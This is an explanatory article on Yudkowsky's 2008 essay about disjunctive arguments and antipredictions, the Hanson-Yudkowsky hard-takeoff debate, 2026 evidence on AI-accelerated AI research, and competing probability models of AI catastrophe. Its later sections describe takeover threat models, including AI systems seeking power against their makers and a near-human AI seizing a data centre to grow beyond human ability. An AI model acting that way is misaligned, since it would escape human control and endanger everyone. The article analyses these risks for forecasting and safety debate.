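# Yudkowsky's "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc." and the claim that AI risk is disjunctive

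## The 2008 post and the debate it belongs to

*Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* is a short essay on how to reason about the future by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence. He posted it on the blog Overcoming Bias on 9 December 2008. Two of the habits he recommends became common in later arguments over AI risk. One is to support a conclusion by several routes, any of which would be enough; logicians call such an "or" claim a disjunction. The other is to make "antipredictions", his word for claims that sound bold but only rule out a small set of outcomes whose probability people overestimate.

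The essay came near the end of a long public argument between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson was one of Overcoming Bias's two main authors, according to the *Robin Hanson* page on LessWrong, the discussion site to which Yudkowsky's posts later moved. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange, most of which ran through November and December 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller.

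Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. A hard takeoff, which both also called "FOOM", is an AI's rise from below human ability to far above it within days or weeks, too fast for others to react or catch up. It would supposedly happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the process that makes AI better, so that each gain speeds the next. Hanson wrote out the argument himself so that he could criticize it. In his version, a machine can rewrite its own source code and redesign its own hardware, while people can barely alter their brains, so its intelligence should grow faster than ours, and faster still as it gets smarter. The system with the higher growth rate eventually wins, whatever its initial handicap, so with a large enough advantage one computer could go in a few days from less than human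 intelligence to being able to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that if you fit any reasonable curves to the history of evolution and human invention, then feed an AI's output back into its own improvement, the result is either flat or explosive, depending on whether the AI is past some threshold.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century, and both wanted some people to work on making it "friendly", meaning that its goals would be good for humans. Hanson wrote on 18 November that their largest disagreement was over the chance that one hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

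### The quarrel over method

Hanson had opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which improves a set of tools in secret, uses the better tools to improve the tools again, and emerges once it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team then lost its funding and dispersed without taking over any industry. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community. This raises the question of why a small team of AIs would be an exception.

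Hanson read the long past as steady growth broken by a few jumps to faster growth, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From the earlier jumps he estimated that another might be due within a century, and that the economy would then double every week to month. So he thought the economy as a whole could speed up abruptly, but he doubted that one project would pull far ahead of everyone else. He based this doubt on concepts from the study of economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tried out on real cases over decades. This reflected a general view about evidence. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far*, summarizes a post that Hanson published on 3 December as a rule that people should not invent abstractions that apply only to distant matters, and should make sure the ones they endorse are also useful for nearer ones.

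Yudkowsky thought the rule failed in the case at issue. He sorted forecasting problems by what one knows about their causes. If every part behaves predictably, as with a moon rocket, you can calculate an outcome no one has seen before. If the problem resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be too hopeful about it, it is better to look at how the earlier ones went. But where the underlying causes themselves change, he held, past cases mislead, and the best available method is what he called the Weak Inside View, which means picturing the causal process and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions only where the support is heavily one-sided. His example was Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power per dollar. Human engineers produced that trend while thinking at human speed. If better-designed minds running a million times faster replaced them, progress should speed up, though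 Yudkowsky declined to say by how much or along what curve.

Hanson objected that this made a false contrast between deep causes and surface resemblance. Whether a hammer is safe to hold up in a lightning storm depends on its length and conductivity, while the cost of carrying it depends on its volume and mass. He argued that every forecast leaves out most details and should be judged by whether the ones it keeps suit its purpose. Yudkowsky answered that someone has to choose the grouping, and that putting farming and self-improving AI under one heading nearly settles the argument in advance. When Hanson appealed to the specialists who had vetted the growth models, Yudkowsky replied that all their professional experience was with humans.

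Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could settle the dispute by pointing to the track record of his concepts. Hanson's had a history of use, but the two disagreed about whether they carry over to machine minds. Yudkowsky's had no comparable history. He partly admitted this when he wondered how his kind of causal reasoning had fared in the past when it clashed with trend-fitting, and could not think of a case. Someone who reasons that way about an unprecedented event needs another check on his confidence, and "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.," posted on 9 December, lists the checks Yudkowsky used.

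### What Yudkowsky recommends

*Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* opens as a follow-up to an earlier post, *Underconstrained Abstractions*. Yudkowsky asks what else there is if finding abstractions that are easy to verify on available data is not enough.

He starts by picturing several specific futures instead of one. He grants that this has mixed benefits, since any specific picture can bias the person who forms it, and says he would much rather have data from a hundred planets in roughly our situation. Without that data, he tries to ask whether a given possibility is allowed or prohibited, rather than what will happen. Some propositions may still seem forced, but they should be rare, because nobody should expect to have strong information about most of the future.

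This habit makes a writer less persuasive, because discussing several possibilities takes more space and sounds unsure. Yudkowsky quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes on lawyers, who avoid telling a jury that the defendant killed for one motive, or a second, or a third, although an "or" claim is more probable than any single version of the story.

Yudkowsky next describes what he calls simplifiability. After working an argument out in detail, he tries to compress it until it would fit on a T-shirt. He would not find the slogan convincing by itself, but if the argument can be compressed this way, even into a form that sounds naive, it probably does not need all its details to be true at once. He gives three such slogans, about AI research that speeds itself up, the short step from chimpanzee to human brains, and the ease of adding hardware. He calls them "to some extent disjunctive", meaning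 that one can imagine a hard takeoff happening even if only one of them were true.

Yudkowsky's three routes lead to a hard takeoff, which is not in itself a disaster, though people often retell this passage as an argument that catastrophe has many routes. He had insisted on this distinction a few weeks earlier, when Hanson seemed to use "unfriendly" for any competitor that came to dominate the rest. Yudkowsky answered that a mind more powerful than any other could still be friendly if it did not go around killing people or ordering them about. To conclude that a takeoff would end in catastrophe, one needs a further argument about the goals such a mind would have, which the post does not give.

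After the slogans, Yudkowsky turns to antipredictions, with examples drawn from lottery tickets, television aliens and the speed of an AI's rise. He says that antipredictions lie close to a maximum-entropy prior, the starting distribution that assumes least beyond what one already knows, and that they sound startling only because human experience has made a small part of the possibilities look large. Here too, a small error in retelling changes the claim, since he does not propose a rule that gives antipredictions a high probability as a class. "You won't win the lottery" is a safe statement because almost every combination of balls loses, and calling it an antiprediction does not make it more probable.

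Yudkowsky says he feels "slightly less nervous" about leaving vetted abstractions behind when an antiprediction has several independent supports, each of which he can simplify. This is a modest answer to Hanson, although Yudkowsky adds in a parenthesis that he considers it sufficient reason not to trust generalizations drawn only from human experience.

The post ends with three tests of how strong a prediction is. The first is to ask what one thinks one knows and why one thinks so. No one has observed the future, so any confidence about it must come from some other source. A person who feels 90% sure but can find reasons for only 60% confidence should become less confident. Yudkowsky calls this a basic step that brains are surprisingly apt to skip.

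In the excuse test, Yudkowsky asks himself how worried he is that he will have to write an excuse explaining why something happened despite his prediction. People can argue enthusiastically for a view while privately preparing for it to fail. Someone who feels no such worry believes the view as an ordinary fact, and should then ask why.

The last test is "So what?" The forecaster imagines that events contradict his clever analysis, and asks whether he would be as indignant as if he had read that Mars had begun to orbit the Sun in squares. If so, he must think his argument is strong enough to constrain what happens as well as to persuade people, and he should be able to state it. Yudkowsky had already tried this test on Hanson in November, asking how indignant Hanson would be if his series of growth jumps failed to continue. Hanson gave that failure a probability between a quarter and a half,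 and so expected "only one or two bits of surprise" (an event of probability 1/2 carries one bit, and an event of probability 1/4 carries two). Yudkowsky said he would be downright indignant if minds a million times faster than human engineers made slower progress than the engineers do.

Both of the tests that rely on feelings measure how firmly a person believes something, and firm beliefs can be wrong. A small example is in the post's comments. Yudkowsky had imagined waking up to find banks charging negative interest on loans, as a milder case than square orbits. A reader replied that banks had already done this, at least briefly, and linked to a *New York Times* markets story dated the day after the post.

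### The first reactions

The sharpest early criticism came from Phil Goetz, who commented as Phil_Goetz6. Goetz had read the passage about allowed and prohibited possibilities as a change of position, and was disappointed that Yudkowsky used it to return to a single prediction. He thought the whole debate had gone this way, because whenever he and others said that outcomes other than FOOM were possible, Yudkowsky kept replying that FOOM was possible, as though this proved it inevitable. He also thought the two sides only appeared to disagree about timing. Critics said that the climb to the first genius-level AI might happen at human speed, and Yudkowsky answered that the climb must eventually become much faster, which may well be true without contradicting them.

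In related comments, Goetz accepted calling FOOM probable but said that calling it "almost inevitable" required equations with specific numbers. Yudkowsky had said that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff quantitatively. Goetz replied that, in that case, Yudkowsky could not claim that it might take an hour or a day but not six months. The distinction between probable and almost inevitable also affects what people should do. Goetz imagined a 90% chance of a situation that kills everyone and a 10% chance of one that people would survive if they left it alone. A strategy that has a 1% chance of rescuing the bad case but makes the good case deadly would cut the overall chance of survival from 10% to 0.9%.

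Goetz is right about the post. Asking whether something is allowed can show only that it is allowed, and imagining a takeoff from a single premise does not make that premise likely. To turn these arguments into a forecast, Yudkowsky would have had to say how probable each route was, and he gives no figures. He does not write "inevitable" either, so the complaint applies more to how he used these arguments across the debate than to any one sentence.

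Goetz had also remarked that he could not recall Hanson ever giving FOOM more than a 5% chance. A commenter, almost certainly Hanson since the reply defends the figure he had published on 18 November, replied that "<1%" was the chance of a single AI suddenly fooming into an unfriendly thing that takes over the world, killing or enslaving everyone. The commenter added that even a 1% risk is serious. The event described in the reply is narrower than the one Hanson had described in November, which did not require the AI to be unfriendly. It also excludes every slower or more widely shared way for AI to do great harm, so it is a misquotation to present the number as Hanson's estimate of AI risk in general.

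The excuse test also led to a wager in the thread. A commenter using the name Unknown wrote that someone would one day design a superintelligent AI with no attention to friendliness, that the world would not end, and that it would be interesting to hear Yudkowsky's excuses. Yudkowsky offered to take $10 immediately and pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if that happened. Unknown mailed the money to the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's employer, with a way to prove later who had sent it, and Yudkowsky confirmed the bet. LessWrong's *Bets registry* lists it among bets to be "decided eventually".

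The optimist pays first because nobody can collect after the end of the world. *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, describes a similar wager he made with Yudkowsky in 2017. It depends on the optimist prepaying the pessimist, who can spend the money while there is still time.

Yudkowsky could have accepted odds of a hundred to one without being 99% sure of doom. Ignoring interest, he gains on average if the event that triggers payment has a probability below 1%, and Unknown gains if it is above 1%. But that event is a conjunction, since it requires that someone build a superintelligence, that its designers ignore friendliness, that the world survive, and that both parties still be around to settle. If Yudkowsky thought there was one chance in ten that the conditions other than survival would be met, he could have put survival in that case as high as 10% and still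 broken even. He also keeps the $10 if no one ever builds such a machine. Interest raises the break-even probability further. Unknown spoke of losing or winning in "20 or 30 years", and at a real return of 5%, $10 grows to about $43 in thirty years, which moves the break-even probability from 1% to 4.3%. Unknown did not need to be much of an optimist either. On the same assumptions, anyone who gave the whole event a 5% chance would have found the bet attractive in 2008, because the expected payment of $50 is more than $43.

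The parties settled some of the wording as they went. Unknown agreed to give the AI a week to do its worst, because Yudkowsky seemed to think that would be enough, and proposed that "superintelligent" should mean clearly more intelligent than any human. Another reader wondered how Unknown would prove that the designers had paid no attention to friendliness. Taken literally, that condition would let Yudkowsky keep the money if the machine came from any laboratory with a safety team. The 2017 bet with Caplan avoids this problem by using a date. Yudkowsky loses if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth on 1 January 2030.

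## How several routes to a hard takeoff add up

Yudkowsky's three T-shirt slogans summarize three longer arguments for a hard takeoff. The argument about research uses his example of Moore's Law. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months when humans do the research, computers doing the research would get faster with each doubling and reach the next one sooner.

Another slogan is that chimpanzees and humans have very similar brain designs, yet humans are far more powerful. Yudkowsky infers that small improvements in design must greatly increase ability, at least around the human level, so an AI near that level would gain a great deal from each improvement. The remaining slogan is that humans have only about four times the brain volume of chimps, while an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times its previous computing power. The AI could become more capable without being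 redesigned, just by running on more machines.

Any one of these routes could be enough even if the others fail. For example, if AI research runs into diminishing returns and small improvements in design bring only small gains, a system slightly below human ability that took over a large data centre might still end up far above human ability within days.

The T-shirt test is about how much an argument depends on its details. A forecast that needs a particular algorithm, a particular company and a particular kind of chip fails if any one is missing, and people are bad at noticing this. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on two groups of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations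 in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher probabilities, although the added condition can only lower the probability.

Compressing an argument into a slogan only partly guards against this mistake, because the shorter version may still depend on the same premises. "Computers are doing the research" fits on a T-shirt, but it assumes machines that can do research, which nobody had in 2008.

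### Adding the probabilities

If the three routes have probabilities a, b and c of leading to a hard takeoff, the chance that at least one of them does is no smaller than the largest of the three probabilities and no larger than their sum (or 1, if the sum is above 1). Its exact value depends on how the routes are related. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is (1−a)(1−b)(1−c), so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1−(1−a)(1−b)(1−c).

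Yudkowsky gave no figures, so the 0.3 for each route below is only an illustration.

| How the three routes are related | Calculation | Chance of a hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 | 0.9 |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.657 |
| They stand or fall together | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| They are independent, but all need a further premise with probability 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.657 | 0.263 |

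The bottom row treats 0.3 as the chance of each route if the shared premise is true. If 0.3 already allows for the premise, multiplying it by 0.4 would count the premise twice. Each route then has a chance of 0.75 given the premise (0.3 / 0.4), and the total is 0.4 × (1 − 0.25³), or about 0.394. On either reading, the total cannot exceed 0.4, however many routes one adds. On the first reading, ten routes would give a total of about 0.389.

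Yudkowsky's routes are not independent, which may be why he called them disjunctive only "to some extent". The slogans about brains and hardware both rely on the comparison with chimps. If humans outdo chimps mainly because humans have language and can build on what earlier generations learned, then neither a slightly better design nor a larger brain explains much of the gap, and both routes become less likely.

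A commenter on the post used other animals to challenge the argument from brain size. The commenter wrote that bottlenose dolphins have twice the brain volume of normal dolphins, and about as much as humans, yet are not massively more powerful than their relatives. The comment also cites Asian elephants, at "5 times the weight". This is a good objection to inferring anything from volume alone. The obvious reply is that human brains are better designed, but then the hardware route depends on software, because a thousand times as much computing power would help only an AI that could use it.

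### Kruel's hidden premises

Alexander Kruel made the most direct objection to the disjunctive argument in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* (2011). He was answering people around the Singularity Institute who said that many separate lines of reasoning supported the danger from AI, so the danger would remain even if all but one were wrong. The danger he discussed was AI wiping out humanity, which goes further than the hard takeoff in Yudkowsky's post. He agreed that general AI could be dangerous in many ways, but only if one first accepted several assumptions he disputed, above all that such an AI would improve itself explosively.

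Kruel's example is a prediction that Mary will buy something at the supermarket. It seems likely if you list reasons that would each be enough (she is hungry, she is thirsty, or she needs a coffee machine), but less likely if you list the conditions that must all hold (she has money, she needs something, and the supermarket is open). Kruel added that he did not even know whether Mary was a human or a dog.

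The bottom row of the table shows the same thing. If the supermarket is closed, it does not matter how many things Mary wants. A shared premise also affects which evidence matters most. Doubling the chance of a single route, from 0.3 to 0.6, raises the total from 0.263 to 0.322, while doubling the chance of the shared premise, from 0.4 to 0.8, raises it to 0.526.

Yudkowsky's three routes share only one of Kruel's two main premises, though, which is that a machine comes close to human ability, at least in AI research. The hardware route could work without any self-improvement. In the research route, explosive self-improvement is the conclusion of the argument, so listing it as an extra premise would count the same doubt twice.

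One reader replied that Kruel's title posed a false choice, because any such claim can be written as an "or" of "ands" or as an "and" of "ors". The example shows that this is true. "The premise holds, and at least one route works" means the same as "the premise holds and the research route works, or the premise holds and the brain route works, or the premise holds and the hardware route works", and both have a probability of 0.263. Kruel had himself quoted Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, making half of this point, that any prediction can be rephrased to sound like a long string of "ands". So calling a forecast "disjunctive" or "conjunctive" does not change how probable it is.

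Kruel also argued that terms such as "general intelligence" seem simple only because they are vague, and that when they are properly defined, each part of the definition becomes another thing that has to be true. This argument works when the definition reveals an assumption nobody had considered, but not when it only spells out what people already meant, because their estimate already covered that. The number of parts also matters less than how doubtful they are. Another commenter tried listing the requirements and gave each of the first three a probability of at least 0.98. If those three are independent, the probability that all of them are true is at least 0.94.

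In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel called the case for a hard takeoff "not disjunctive, but rather strongly conjunctive" and listed his own requirements. Fast self-improvement has to be logically possible, physically possible and economically feasible. It also has to be the default result of building general AI, and people have to develop general AI quickly. He used antimatter to show why feasibility is a separate question. Half a gram would match the Hiroshima bomb, but producing it would take two billion years.

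Anything economically feasible is also physically and logically possible, so the first three of the five requirements amount to one. If someone gave each of the five a probability of 0.7 and multiplied them as though they were independent, the result would be 0.168. Without the two redundant requirements, it would be 0.343. The last two requirements are also stronger than necessary, because a hard takeoff could happen once without being the default, and it could follow decades of slow human work.

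### Whether people misjudge "or" claims

Part of the appeal of Yudkowsky's method is the idea that people underrate "or" claims. In 2006, Yudkowsky had already quoted a shorter version of Dawes's remark about lawyers, credited to page 133 of a 1988 book. That version has "this or that or the other" in place of the murderer's three motives. The remark is an observation about how lawyers argue, not experimental evidence that juries underrate such claims.

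The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel tested the idea in 1973 by letting people choose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag. One bet paid if a single draw from a half-red bag came up red, a chance of 0.50. Another paid if seven draws in a row came up red from a bag that was 90% red, with each marble put back before the next draw, a chance of 0.48. A third paid if at least one of seven such draws came up red from a bag that was 10% red, a chance of 0.52. Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven, which is the reverse of the order of the odds.

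Tversky and Kahneman cited this result in 1974 to support the general claim that people overestimate the probability of "and" events and underestimate that of "or" events. They thought people start from the chance of a single draw and adjust too little. By 2011 the claim had entered the argument about AI. Kruel quotes a draft by Luke Muehlhauser, of the Singularity Institute, which cites the 1974 paper to suggest that people underestimate the chance of an intelligence explosion because many paths could lead to one. But Bar-Hillel's subjects knew the contents of each bag, and the draws were independent, whereas nobody knows how probable each route to a hard takeoff is or whether the routes are independent.

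Later work found an error in the opposite direction. Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that Stanford students, on average, put the chance that a random death was from natural causes at 58% when they judged it as a single category. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figures were 32% as a single category and 53% in parts. The true shares were about 92% natural and 8% unnatural, so listing the parts made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

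Yudkowsky describes a similar result from 1993, in which researchers asked business students about to travel to Bangkok what they would pay for terrorism insurance. The students offered an average of $17.19 to cover the flight home, $13.90 to cover both flights and $7.44 to cover the entire trip, although the trip includes both flights.

These findings suggest that the wording of a question about a hard takeoff will affect the answer. People may give too low a probability if the question doesn't list any routes, and too high a total if they rate three vivid routes one by one. The experiments do not show which error is larger for this kind of forecast, so they are a poor reason to raise an estimate.

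### Computers doing the research in 2026

In 2008 the slogan about research was a thought experiment. The best public evidence on how far it has come true is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. The team estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

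The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central judgement. Still, the condition in Yudkowsky's slogan is now at least partly true, although he wrote about the price of computing power and the 2026 gains come largely from better methods of building AI.

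Doubling the pace of progress would fit two years of progress into one, but a hard takeoff would happen in days or weeks. To reach that speed, each acceleration has to cause further acceleration, and researchers disagree about how likely that is.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must already be working far more than twice as fast. Capability depends on both methods and computing power, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so progressing two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also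 uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra estimates a speedup of about ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic staff informally report.

Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But in the same calculation, about ten times as much research labour has only doubled the pace, which shows how much resistance there is.

Tom Davidson, of the research organization Forethought, considers each link in the loop separately. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) finds the link from better AI to labour much stronger than expected. The doubled pace also rules out the most pessimistic view of the next link, that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel the benefit of the extra labour.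 But such a shortage could still appear later, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but he thinks an explosion afterwards is only moderately more likely than he did before, and calls it "far from inevitable".

Forethought had published a more mathematical analysis in August, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which focuses on "generation time", the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. The paper discusses a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that is almost a mathematical version of the T-shirt slogan. If the first doubling takes Yudkowsky's 18 months, the next takes 9, the one after that 4.5, and so on. These times add up to 36 months, so the model predicts infinitely many doublings within three years.

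That result depends on the generation time falling towards zero fast enough. If the trips took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total would grow without limit, and growth would not become infinite by any date. According to the paper, real generation times are highly unlikely to approach zero, because steps such as training a model or building chips take some minimum time. If that minimum were one month, Solomonoff's doublings would settle at one a month, or about 4,000-fold growth a year. That would be extraordinary, but too slow for a hard takeoff lasting two weeks, which is less time than one doubling would take.

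However, a hard takeoff does not need infinite growth. One pass through the loop would be enough if it produced a large enough jump, and the slogan about brains suggests that such a jump is possible near the human level. So the routes can support one another as well as serve as alternatives.

No measurement over a limited period can show whether growth will explode, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. Growth of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continues it never becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore treats short-run measurements as limited evidence and recommends tracking generation times directly. METR's doubling is limited evidence for the same reason. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026)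 points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

Faster research can be dangerous without a hard takeoff. If AI made progress ten times faster but didn't otherwise change the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

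The assessment covers one company, and Hanson's main doubt in 2008 was whether one project could leave the others behind. If all the leading developers speed up together, the result looks more like the fast-growing economy he expected. But even if a rival stays the same amount of time behind the leader, the gap in ability grows as progress speeds up. At twice the old pace, a rival six months behind is behind by what used to be a year of progress, and at ten times the old pace, by what used to be five years.

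## Whether an AI catastrophe needs many steps or has many routes

The argument that a hard takeoff would lead to catastrophe needs further claims about what the AI would want and whether anyone could stop it. Critics multiply the probabilities of those claims and get a small number. Yudkowsky's side lists what has to go right for humanity to survive, and concludes that survival is unlikely. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of each approach. Joseph Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring six conditions to all hold, while Nate Soares treats any one of many conditions as enough to cause it.

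If survival requires A and B and C, then catastrophe follows from not-A or not-B or not-C. Suppose each of the three has a 0.9 chance of going right, given that the ones before it did. The probability of survival is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The chances that the first failure is at A, B or C are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, which add up to the remaining 0.271. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could kill everyone into five pathways, and call it tautological that survival requires preventing all five. That is correct, but it is not evidence of how likely the five are.

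The choice of list still affects people's answers. Someone who has no idea and says 50% to every question will put the chance of catastrophe at 1.6% if the questions are about six steps that catastrophe requires, and at 98.4% if they are about six things that survival requires.

People also disagree about which outcome is the default. In the discussion under Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) argued that a 5% chance of disaster is just as confident a forecast as a 95% chance. To him, disaster looked like the naive extrapolation from the present. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that "X happens" and "X doesn't happen" are not symmetrical when X is a specific event. He said that most events as specific as people building an AI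 that permanently disempowers them don't happen, so expecting this one requires an argument, and he found the argument "brittle and conjunctive". The mirror relation can't settle this disagreement, because it holds whichever outcome one starts from.

### Silver's six stages

In March 2016 Yudkowsky named the error he thought the critics were making, and illustrated it with the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump had to get through, given him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 74%.

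Yudkowsky's "multiple-stage fallacy" is making an event look improbable by splitting it into stages and multiplying their probabilities. He attributed it to three errors. First, people use the chance of each stage as it looks today, when they should imagine a world in which every earlier stage has already happened. Even people who know this adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than being surprised. Second, they forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage, which would make some items on the list unnecessary. Third, they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list pushes the probability of any event towards zero. Ten stages at 80% each come to 11%, so a sceptic who wants a low answer has a motive to add stages.

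*Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia version of the argument, concedes that Silver's 2% may not have been far wrong. It places the mistake in the 50% he gave each of the last two stages. If Silver had kept his 50% for each of the first four stages and used the markets' 74% for the last two together, he would have got 4.6%, which is still low. The markets' figure in March also reflected much more than the fact that Trump had passed four stages, so it is not quite the one Silver should have used in August.

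Yudkowsky was most scathing about the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work, meaning whether people frozen at death could one day be revived. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional on nothing having gone wrong earlier, and that he had left out other routes because one was far likelier than the rest. He resented the hint that he wanted a low answer, since he would love cryonics to work. He also wanted more examples of people using the method, and evidence of whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

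A reader defended part of the criticism. Kaufman's figures gave roughly a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would also raise the chance that someone develops a way to revive people. Kaufman would have had to make adjustments like this for about thirty estimates.

Multiplying the chances of each step is still valid. The chance of A and B and C is always the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, times the chance of C given both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this rule does not assume the events are independent. To account for Yudkowsky's missing routes, the paper takes the chance of an existential outcome through the catastrophe being modelled and adds the chance of one that comes some other way, such as a gradual loss of control. Anyone who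 leaves out the second term is assuming that it is zero. Gregory Lewis, who had used this kind of breakdown in his own forecasting, said in the 2021 discussion that breaking forecasts into steps like this often improves accuracy, because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen.

### Carlsmith's premises and Soares's requirements

Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) at the foundation Open Philanthropy. His model covers AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what power would do for those plans. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true by 2070:

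- People can build such systems at a feasible cost (65%).
- They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
- Systems that would not seek power against their makers' wishes are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
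- That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith knew of Yudkowsky's objection and accepted some of it. He called his result a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for instance if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity. But he warned that a short list of premises can hide steps, just as a long one can exaggerate them. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, and then as a list of reasons why humanity would be fine. The answers matched his original 5%, although he admitted that this proved little because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

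The same structure gives very different results with other people's numbers. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, or 4% on reflection. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, got 30% in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at MIRI, used the three-premise version in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, entered 85%, 95% and 95%, and got 77%. So a list of steps need not produce a low number. Most of the gap between Carlsmith and Lifland comes from two premises, that safe systems will be difficult to build (40% for Carlsmith, 75% for Lifland) and that the damage will grow into a total loss of power (40% and 80%). Using Lifland's figures for those two premises raises Carlsmith's result from 5% to 19%.

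Lifland thought the structure had lowered even his own estimate. Readers who work through the premises tend to picture one AI system and ask whether it would take over, but safety requires a world where nobody ever deploys a system that would. Carlsmith agreed that this was important and that he could have stressed it more, but he did not want to estimate the chance of a good future in general, which would have to account for misuse and every other danger.

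In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares argued that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many conditions to hold, and he put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. The conditions fall into three groups. First, the world has to be in a state where some plan for using AI can prevent disaster, and a leading organization has to know the plan and have time to carry it out. Second, researchers have to foresee every lethal technical problem in time to solve it. Third, the organization that develops AGI first has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, without leaking the technology.

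Soares anticipated the complaint that he was multiplying correlated probabilities. He agreed that they are correlated, because a civilization able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. He wrote that adding problems to the list therefore cannot lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. If there is a 10% chance that people are competent enough to handle every problem that comes up, the chance of survival is at least 10%, however many problems are listed.

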